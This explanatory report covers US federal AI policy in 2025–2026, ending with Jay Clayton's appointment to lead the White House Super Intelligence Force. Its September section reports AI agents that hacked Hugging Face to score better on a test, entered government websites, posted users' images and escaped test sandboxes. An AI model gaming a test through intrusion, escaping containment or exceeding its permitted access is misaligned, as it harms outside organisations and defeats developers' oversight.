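# Jay Clayton and the White House Super Intelligence Force

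## US federal AI policy before September 2026

On 4 October 2026 President Donald Trump put Jay Clayton, his Director of National Intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force named after Trump's new term for AI. The task force coordinates federal work on AI and answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026) uses "czar", Washington's informal title for such a coordinator.

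The government had changed course on AI several times in the twenty months before Clayton took over. Trump came into office promising to lift controls on AI and spent much of 2025 trying to stop the states from adding their own. In the spring of 2026, the White House moved towards testing models before release because one new model was good enough at breaking into computer systems to alarm the Treasury Secretary. By then, the adviser who had coordinated AI policy had left.

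### Frontier models and the offices that deal with them

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. The companies that build such models are called frontier developers; PBS gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as examples. Every major release changes which models qualify, so a rule about "the most advanced models" applies to different systems every few months.

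No federal agency exists to regulate these models, so the work has fallen to offices created for other purposes. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI), a Cabinet-level official, oversees the 18 US intelligence agencies but has no regulatory power over companies. One of those agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), intercepts foreign signals and protects classified networks. It is part of the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, directs military research and engineering. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), chaired by Andrew Ferguson, polices business conduct, mainly under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices.

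The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), under Scott Kupor, manages the civilian federal workforce. It matters here because the government has few people who understand frontier models. Since 2025 OPM has run Tech Force, a programme that brings technologists into government for limited tours, as Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* explains. (Horizon itself places technical experts in federal offices.)

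The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), to which the Force would later assign work, can make recommendations but not decisions. Its members are largely executives and outside experts. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the appointment of Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and Horizon also lists the investor Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Several of the president's AI advisers therefore run or finance the businesses that any AI policy would affect.

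The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department, conducts the government's civilian AI testing. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed and restructured it in June 2025, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). Lutnick made it the industry's main point of contact for testing and told it to conduct unclassified evaluations of models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers.

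### Deregulation and the Action Plan

Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. Three days later he signed his own order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The government mainly lost access to information. Biden had set up a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a powerful model to learn what harm it could do. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* argues that Trump thereby discarded tools for finding the risks his officials were reacting to in 2026. This argument relies partly on hindsight, and collecting test results is not the same as having a plan to act on them. Still, the government had to rebuild its channel to developers when officials became alarmed about those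 risks.

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, wrote it after receiving more than 10,000 public comments. Its three aims were to speed up innovation, build more American infrastructure such as data centres, and lead in diplomacy and security. On the same day, Trump signed orders to ease permitting for data centres, promote exports of American AI, and keep "woke" models out of the federal government.

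Most of the plan concerned growth, but it also addressed risks. The House Science Committee summary lists recommendations for research into interpretability (how AI systems work inside) and AI control (ways to keep systems under human direction). The plan gave CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier models for dangers to national security. It also recommended that federally funded laboratories screen orders for synthetic DNA and that CAISI and its parent institute strengthen the government's capacity to respond to AI incidents. These were recommendations to agencies and imposed no duties on developers.

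### David Sacks and the campaign against state laws

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump fundraiser, was the person most closely associated with this programme. Trump named him AI and crypto czar in December 2024 to guide policy in both fields and make America the leader in them (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*). His formal title was Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, and he served as a special government employee. That status let him keep his investments and private work, but he had to stand aside from matters affecting his own holdings and could work for the government for no more than 130 days in any twelve months.

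In office Sacks presided over a loosening of Biden's restrictions on shipments of AI chips to China, according to Bose, a Reuters reporter. At home his main cause was a single national standard in place of state AI laws. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) carries the executive order of 11 December 2025 in which Trump took up that cause. A president cannot repeal a state law, so Trump went about it indirectly:

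- The Attorney General was to form a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
- The FTC chairman was to explain when Section 5 overrides state law.

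At this point the administration wanted to use the FTC's power to protect developers. It based the FTC's task on the view that some state laws force developers to alter truthful outputs; Trump's example was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination". On this reasoning, an altered output deceives the consumer, which Section 5 forbids, and the state law must give way because federal law prevails over it. The argument assumes that a model's unaltered output is the truthful one, which a state legislating against discrimination would dispute.

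Every part of the order that assigned work also gave Sacks a say in it. The policy therefore depended on a part-time adviser whose permitted working days were running out. Senator Warren's office (2025) had calculated that, if Sacks had worked every business day since the inauguration, his 130th day was 25 July 2025. The White House replied that he counted only the days on which he acted as czar, while his firm said he split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley. There was no public record of the count. On 26 March 2026 Sacks announced that he had used up his days and would become co-chair of PCAST alongside Kratsios. The Institute for Family Studies' *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2026) called him Silicon Valley's "primary advocate inside the White House".

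Six days before he left, the administration published the legislative proposal that the December order had told Sacks and Kratsios to prepare. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to bar states from regulating AI development at all. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, their zoning powers over data centres, and control of their own use of AI. The framework also asked Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, and to rely instead on existing regulators and industry standards.

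Only one bullet point in the framework's seven chapters covers the danger of frontier models. In it, the White House asked Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand what frontier models can do and have plans to deal with the consequences. Brookings complained that the framework left out the question of who governs the companies in charge of AI. The effort to override state laws was still unfinished in June. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a bipartisan draft bill was then in circulation and the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the Colorado law.

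### The Mythos model

On 7 April 2026, less than three weeks after the framework appeared, Anthropic announced a model named Mythos but declined to release it to the public. The company said Mythos could outdo human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to selected customers. Under an accompanying scheme, Project Glasswing, firms such as Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase would use the model to find flaws in important software before attackers did (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*).

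Some in the industry suspected a marketing ploy. Sacks, a regular critic of Anthropic, disagreed. He explained that as a model gets better at writing code, it also gets better at finding bugs. Some of those bugs are vulnerabilities, and a model that can combine several of them can produce a working attack. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and found it a "step up" on earlier models, able to exploit systems with weak security. Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, said other companies would have similar systems within months and that Chinese models with freely downloadable weights would follow in a year to eighteen months. He was right about other companies. By 5 May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos.

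This changed who in Washington cared about AI risk. According to Horizon, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks on the day of the announcement, although the Treasury had played little part in AI policy until then. Vice President JD Vance told AI companies' chief executives that such models threatened small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, according to SarkariForms' *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, a repost of a Wall Street Journal report. Politicians could take these harms seriously without having a view on the long-term future of AI, because the harms were familiar and had identifiable victims.

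In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because the company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court, and in March a federal judge blocked Trump's ban. Despite the dispute, Wiles arranged to meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April.

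Officials then argued for several weeks over what to do. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that future models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug", but Wiles and Sacks quickly played this down. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) described a dispute over whether the Commerce Department or the national security agencies should handle testing. CAISI had announced new testing agreements with frontier developers, but days later its staff were ordered, without explanation, to take the web page down. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* identified three camps: Commerce, the intelligence agencies, and officials who wanted no new controls.

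Trump was due to sign an executive order in front of technology executives on 21 May, but he cancelled the signing, telling reporters that he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) links the cancellation to calls from Sacks and other industry leaders. Neither Bessent nor Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, knew in advance that Trump would postpone the order, according to Lawfare. If both accounts are right, Sacks, a former official with only an advisory post, had more influence that day than the two officials who were supposed to be running the response.

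### The June order and memorandum

Trump signed a shorter order on 2 June, without a ceremony. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a procedure for examining frontier models before release, which officials had 60 days to design. It works in four steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber-defence agency, build a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can carry out cyberattacks.
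2. The NSA's director, after consulting other offices, decides how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model" and which models do.
3. A developer may ask whether a model in development qualifies and, if it does, may give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The government and the developer together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive the model early so that they can repair their systems.

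The 30 days in the order run up to the model's release to other trusted partners, which may come well before its public release. Press accounts commonly described the period as a review before public release. Trump also specified that this part of the order does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit. The law firm King & Spalding records that the White House denied overseeing AI models at all, calling such oversight "government overreach".

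A company can refuse access to its model, but according to Breaking Defense (2026) it cannot refuse assessment, because the NSA may benchmark and designate the model without the company's consent and need not share the result. The designation carries no penalty under the order, but it would put on file a government finding that the product is dangerous in the hands of hackers, and a company would have reason to fear what other agencies might do with that finding.

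The order also covered cyber defence. It directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse in which companies and agencies would share the work of finding software flaws and distributing fixes. It also directed CISA to issue binding instructions to civilian agencies, and CISA soon required them to address the highest-risk vulnerabilities within three days, Horizon reports.

Three days after the order, the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced one of Biden's national security memoranda. Its main purpose is to speed up the government's own use of AI in defence and intelligence, and it gave agencies 120 days to change their purchasing so that they could bring in the newest models from several suppliers. Trump also required agencies to make sure that no supplier could switch off or alter a system on which the military depends, and to end contracts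 with companies that repeatedly acted against the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year. These requirements seem to reflect the earlier quarrel with Anthropic.

The memorandum was more important for the DNI than the June order, which does not name that office. The memorandum puts the DNI in charge of collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI, and has the office work with the Pentagon and the NSA to write a joint strategy for AI risk and common testing methods. OPM was to start building a reserve of outside AI experts the government could call on. The 120-day deadlines for these tasks fell on 3 October, the day before Trump announced the Force.

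The limits of the voluntary scheme became clear almost immediately. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from two of the company's newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by cutting off all its customers. Officials believed they knew of a way around Fable 5's safeguards; Anthropic called it a narrow flaw of a kind found in other models. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), the research firm Gartner said no government had previously blocked a model that customers were already using.

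Critics said this amounted to licensing. It did not strictly contradict the June order, in which Trump had disclaimed new licensing powers but left existing ones, such as export controls, untouched. The problem for developers was that a company could take part in every step of the voluntary process and still lose a product overnight, because a department with only a consulting role in that process could act under a different law.

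### Who was responsible in the summer of 2026

Trump did not name a new czar when Sacks left. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Sacks's influence was divided in June among Wiles, who had not usually handled AI policy day to day; Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, who continued the campaign against state laws; and Cairncross, who was holding his own technical meetings. Sriram Krishnan, the other adviser closely involved, planned to leave by the end of the month. The June documents spread the formal duties even more widely.

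| Office | Main task on AI security | Difficulty that summer |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Runs the clearinghouse for software flaws; helps design the benchmark and the voluntary scheme | New to AI policy |
| NSA | Decides which models are "covered" | OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to do the evaluating |
| CISA | Directs the cyber defence of civilian agencies; helps design the benchmark | No Senate-confirmed director; about a third of its staff lost in a year |
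| National Cyber Director | Advises at nearly every step | A few dozen staff, some of them leaving |
| CAISI, through its parent institute | Advises on the benchmark and the voluntary scheme | Uncertain future despite its testing experience |
| DNI | Leads intelligence work on foreign AI | No named role in the June order |

CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* objected that the Treasury was leading while the offices with cyber expertise only advised. That is true of the clearinghouse, but in model testing the NSA and CISA have equal standing with the Treasury, and the NSA's director makes the most important decision. The greater weakness was in coordination at the top. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis et al., 2026) reported that Bessent complained privately that Cairncross was moving too slowly, and Axios reported that their clash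 deepened after the export-control episode. Congress had created Cairncross's office to coordinate cyber policy across agencies, but he could not direct a Cabinet secretary. Wiles perhaps could, but also had to run the rest of the White House.

The benchmark in the new procedures covers only cyberattacks. Two days before the export controls, Amodei had asked for mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and the use of AI to speed up research that worsens the other three. Neither document required companies to tell the government when an intruder got into their systems or when one of their models did something dangerous. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" to cover malfunctions as well as attacks, but the term appears nowhere else in the published text.

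## September 2026: security incidents, calls to slow down and the White House Accord

By the end of July, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their own models had broken into other organisations' computer systems while working on tasks the companies had set them during training or testing. No hacker had directed the models. The June documents did not require developers to report such cases. More disclosures followed through September. The heads of both companies called for slower development, but Trump refused. On 29 September he and six technology leaders signed a voluntary safety pact.

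### Models in other organisations' systems

The most serious known case involved OpenAI. In July a large group of its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hundreds of agents coordinated to do better on a cybersecurity test, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. OpenAI first saw the intrusion as a security problem. It later concluded, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), that the models had resorted to "misaligned" strategies, meaning ones their developers did not want, to solve hard tasks. The new diagnosis matters because a company can close a security hole once it has found it, but if the trouble lies in how a model pursues a goal, the model may find another way out.

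On 30 July, Anthropic reported three similar incidents, which it had found by reviewing more than 141,000 of its test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Each involved a real organisation that had not agreed to take part in a test. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates the incidents to between April and July and attributes them to badly configured test environments. Anthropic strengthened its security, reorganised some of its work and temporarily halted part of its training. Kahn (2026) noted the pause on 1 September in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*. Meta disclosed a testing incident of its own in August, and by 10 September Anthropic had reported a fourth case.

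### Amodei and Altman ask for a slower pace

Amodei had been pressing Washington since June, when he complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far more slowly than AI. On Saturday 12 September he published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) gives his two main reasons: AI is getting better at building the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of agents could do. He worried that in six to twelve months such a swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" and of causing hundreds of billions of dollars or more in damage if there were no guardrails.

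This forecast was a large extrapolation from one company's systems to the whole internet. It depends on Amodei's first reason. If models speed up research on their successors, a year will bring more progress than past experience suggests, and safeguards designed for today's agents will become outdated sooner.

Altman agreed with him that weekend. He wrote that slowing down would be worth it and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He wanted the government's help with international coordination in particular. Musk also favoured more government oversight. The following Monday, Microsoft published a code of conduct meant to keep humans in control of AI.

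### Trump's "hoax" posts

Trump responded on Monday 14 September with a series of posts on Truth Social. He called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX" and himself the "Hoax Buster". RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that he likened the warnings to those about climate change, which he has also dismissed. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day he phoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was being interviewed on stage in Los Angeles, and told the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, saw this as a sharp escalation of the administration's long opposition to AI regulation. Trump was now presenting the safety debate as another attack on him, like the Russia investigation and his impeachments.

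His most substantial reason for refusing a slowdown was that America was ahead of China, and Chinese companies could overtake American ones that slowed down. This is a serious objection to a slowdown by American companies alone, but a weaker one to Altman's request, which was for coordination between countries. Companies cannot negotiate that themselves, but a president can.

Trump also questioned the executives' motives, asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as a reason for suspicion, but a request that runs against a company's interests can equally be a sign that its leaders are sincere. A more pointed suspicion would be that the largest developers could afford to comply with rules that their smaller competitors could not. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts came closer to this when they suggested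 that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" linked to the election season and to the growing threat from open-source AI models, which anyone may download and adapt.

Trump also said his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. It had blocked two of the company's models in June. By taking credit for this, he implicitly accepted that some AI products are dangerous. Across the posts, he denied the most extreme scenario, a takeover by machines, but left room for government action against more ordinary harms.

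### The lawsuit of 18 September

Four days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's xAI). They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had seen this kind of legal risk and had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety with one another. Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

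Federal antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If rival companies agreed to release better products more slowly, their customers would have grounds to complain. The subscribers' difficulty is proving that there was an agreement, because several executives can reach the same opinion after the same frightening events, and say so in public, without promising one another anything. To win, the subscribers would probably need evidence of coordination beyond the public statements.

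Even a weak case made the companies' dilemma harder. Sacks wrote that month that the technology leaders should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. Duster presents this as support for the executives' warnings, but that is hard to reconcile with Sacks's talk of a "psyop". The remark reads more naturally as a challenge to act without waiting for regulation. The advice was legally sound for a single company. Anthropic or OpenAI could pause whenever it liked, but it would bear the whole burden and could lose its lead to a competitor that carried on. A joint slowdown would solve that problem, but the subscribers said it was illegal.

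### OpenAI's disclosures in late September

In the last full week of September, the public learned that Hugging Face was not an isolated case. About three months earlier, in June, OpenAI's agents had also entered Australian government websites without authorisation, including a service that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI apologised for the intrusion and its handling of it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September. It also offered to work with Australia on how developers and governments should identify, disclose and respond to such behaviour by AI agents.

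On Friday 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online. It declined to say whether the images showed real people or when the agents had posted them, according to *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026). People briefed on the matter told the reporters that OpenAI was still trying to establish how much its agents had done, two months after it announced the Hugging Face attack.

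*OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also visited two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and used Census Bureau data. OpenAI said the agents had seen only public information and that it had found no sign of a compromise. According to the same article, Transluce, an independent research lab that evaluates AI systems, found that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried a crude hack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its systems. Transluce also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and at sites in five states, but could not clearly trace all of it to OpenAI.

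OpenAI notified dozens of outside organisations, beginning with those whose security its models might have bypassed or whose services they might have disrupted. It said that a notice did not necessarily mean there had been a security incident. In some cases, agents had posted material on other people's sites and left the owners to clean it up, which the company termed "agent spam". OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Altman admitted that the review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

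On 26 September, Mills cited unnamed sources in reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents. An incident was defined broadly as any case in which a model took steps that an outside evaluator would consider problematic. The total included failed attempts and tests in which the companies deliberately provoked their models, and most cases had caused no known harm outside the laboratory.

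The number of incidents reached the tens of thousands largely because AI models were run so many times. Anthropic had just published a safety report on its model Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its sandbox, the sealed environment used for testing, in 1.5 per cent of runs of an experiment designed so that the model could not complete its task without escaping. The same rate over a million runs would give 15,000 incidents. The figure of tens of thousands shows that misbehaviour was common enough for developers to need routine ways of finding it and deciding which cases were serious, but not that AI models were breaking into tens of thousands of organisations. Some of the executives and researchers Mills spoke to had limited confidence that companies could prevent misbehaviour altogether.

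### The White House Accord

Trump met the technology leaders at the White House on Tuesday 29 September. They signed a document titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed as well. The six other signatories were:

- Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google
- Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic
- Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta
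- Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI
- Elon Musk of xAI
- Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia

Altman was giving the main speech at OpenAI's developer conference that day. Microsoft, despite its new code of conduct, was not among the signatories.

The text fills a single page, with the signatures on a second. Companies that train and deploy frontier models commit themselves to "four layers of controls and audits", which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out almost in full:

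1. **Internal controls.** Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team that checks the controls.** The company gives this team the power to make sure that its controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes any problems.
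3. **Outside auditors.** An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the same things.
4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the company's board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of checkers, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

As Mascellino (2026) observed in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the clause on hacking is an obvious response to the summer's incidents. The reference to training may matter more. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had caused trouble during training and testing, inside the companies' own research operations, and the Accord at least applies to that stage. The voluntary procedure in the June order, by contrast, centres on measuring a model's skill at cyberattacks and preparing others for its release.

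The Accord's structure resembles the way American listed companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of independent directors. But the Accord lacks accounting's legal requirement for an outside audit, a federally supervised body to inspect the audit firms, an auditor's opinion that investors can read, and agreed standards for judging the results. Under the Accord, an auditor judges whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do, so a weak safeguard could pass if it works as designed.

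None of the four layers requires developers to inform the government, either. Reports go only to the company's board, so a developer could comply fully with the Accord without telling any official that its models had entered someone else's network. The layers also don't affect the pace of development, the subject of Amodei's essay.

The companies agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and share good practice. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI made this promise to meet with competitors eleven days after customers had sued them, alleging collusion. Common safety standards are easier to defend under antitrust law than a joint limit on the pace of development, but Trump's signature does not exempt anyone from that law. In October, the Force set up a working group for the Accord.

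The Accord ends with the statement that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The companies say they are committed to the steps in any case. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) took this to mean that the administration was considering whether to give the agreement legal force, but the wording is less definite and sets no date or condition. The statement is still notable because Trump signed it fifteen days after writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a president like himself.

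### What "morally binding" can mean

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Mascellino noted that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of consequences for a company that breaks its commitments. Companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. According to TechSpot, Trump spoke of a board that would oversee the safety of AI tools, but the text provides only for committees of each company's own directors.

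A promise without a penalty can still have some effect. Six well-known people put their names to specific arrangements, and journalists, investors and employees can ask whether a company has hired an outside evaluator or formed a board committee. A false answer could damage the company's reputation, and might even lead to FTC action if customers had relied on a promise the company wasn't keeping. But reputational pressure depends on what outsiders can see, and they may be able to learn that an audit took place but not that it went badly.

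*Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Newsweek mocked the phrase, arguing that AI cannot conceive of morality and that few people associate the word with corporate boardrooms. The first objection is misplaced because the companies, not their models, made the promise. The second is fair because, under the Accord, the public is asked to trust the same executives whose controls had just failed.

Sacks took a more favourable view, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Some evidence supported him. Anthropic and OpenAI had both suspended training that summer without being ordered to, and Anthropic had commissioned an outside safety organisation to examine its models' behaviour. Developers also know their systems better than any agency does. But both pauses came after models had entered other organisations' systems.

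On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The report made self-policing harder to defend. The Accord's second and fourth layers address this failure by giving an internal team real power and sending its reports to independent directors. Whether they would have changed anything at OpenAI depends on whether the executives let the team use that power and whether the directors were prepared to overrule the executives, and the Accord leaves both to the company.

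Amodei signed the Accord but told reporters that it was only "a start". At the meeting he said that if the companies and the president did this right, "we can win safely". This put his case for caution in terms that Trump could accept, since winning meant staying ahead of China. His description of the Accord as a start fits the document better than Sacks's description does. Later rules could use the Accord as an outline, but they would still need to add a standard for the auditors, a duty to report and a penalty.

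### The order renaming AI

On the same day, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". The order and the Accord are separate documents (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), although some coverage confused the two. The companies did not sign the order, and it has nothing to do with safety.

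Trump had proposed the new name at the United Nations General Assembly about a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then let his Truth Social followers choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" won 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes and that the order cites no other consultation.

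The White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) applies to letters, websites, reports, policy papers and other documents that are not law. Existing rules, contracts and grants keep the term "artificial intelligence". The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence: a machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. That definition is broad enough to cover both frontier models and software that recommends films. The order gave Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in the statute.

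The name is confusing because the AI industry already used "superintelligence", usually written as one word, for a still hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities. When Senator Bernie Sanders calls for a ban on superintelligence, he does not mean the systems that federal agencies now describe as Super Intelligence. Trump had also given the whole field a name associated with the scenario he had called a hoax two weeks earlier.

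Agencies have mostly complied, though unevenly. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that introduces an initiative on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. Half of the twelve projects in an Energy Department announcement have "AI" in their names. California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep the old term, and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would keep it too, except for models at or near the level that "super intelligence" originally described. Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy. In early December he defended the new name again, but added that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

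## Why Trump chose Jay Clayton

When Trump met the technology leaders on 29 September, he had been without an AI czar for six months. Five days later he gave the work to Clayton, who had become Director of National Intelligence only on 3 August. Clayton was known as a corporate lawyer and financial regulator, and his official biography lists no job at a technology company. But he knew how the government gets companies to check themselves and report what they find, a problem the Accord had left largely unsolved.

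### Lawyer, regulator and prosecutor

Clayton has degrees in engineering and law from the University of Pennsylvania and in economics from Cambridge, according to *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026), a press release from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which he now runs. He became a partner at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell in January 2001 and helped lead its corporate practice and cybersecurity group.

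Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, from May 2017 to December 2020. ODNI credits him with streamlining market rules and with more than 2,300 enforcement actions, which brought in over $10 billion in penalties and surrendered profits. The SEC requires companies to disclose the facts, has outside auditors check their accounts, and punishes false statements, but it does not decide whether their shares are worth buying. It also supervises the body that inspects audit firms.

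He then returned to Sullivan & Cromwell as an adviser and chaired the board of Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, from March 2021 to April 2025, according to his answers in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Walter Clayton* (2026). He also chaired American Express's audit committee, which is much like the board committees in the Accord.

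In 2025 Clayton became US attorney for the Southern District of New York, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. His office prosecuted Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela, members of Mexican drug cartels and an alleged member of an Iranian-backed militia. In his opening remarks to the Senate, published as *Statement of Jay Clayton* (2026), he presented this work as security experience. He said he dealt personally with senior officials at the Treasury, the State Department and the Pentagon, and had confronted Chinese exploitation of American markets while at the SEC.

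### The dispute over Bill Pulte

Trump chose Clayton as intelligence chief because an earlier choice had gone badly. PBS's *What to know about Jay Clayton* reported that Tulsi Gabbard resigned as DNI on 22 May, citing her husband's cancer diagnosis. Trump picked Bill Pulte, the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, to stand in for her. Pulte had no intelligence experience, and as a housing official he had been willing to investigate Trump's political adversaries. Axios' *Trump picks Jay Clayton for Director of National Intelligence* reported that Pulte won the post by promising to lay off much of ODNI's workforce. Trump had long considered the office superfluous.

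Members of both parties objected to Pulte, and Trump's insistence on him wrecked a bipartisan deal to renew Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad. On the morning of 11 June, a day before Section 702 was due to expire, the House rejected an extension 218 to 198. Trump announced Clayton's nomination the same day. An administration official told Axios that John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, had recommended Clayton.

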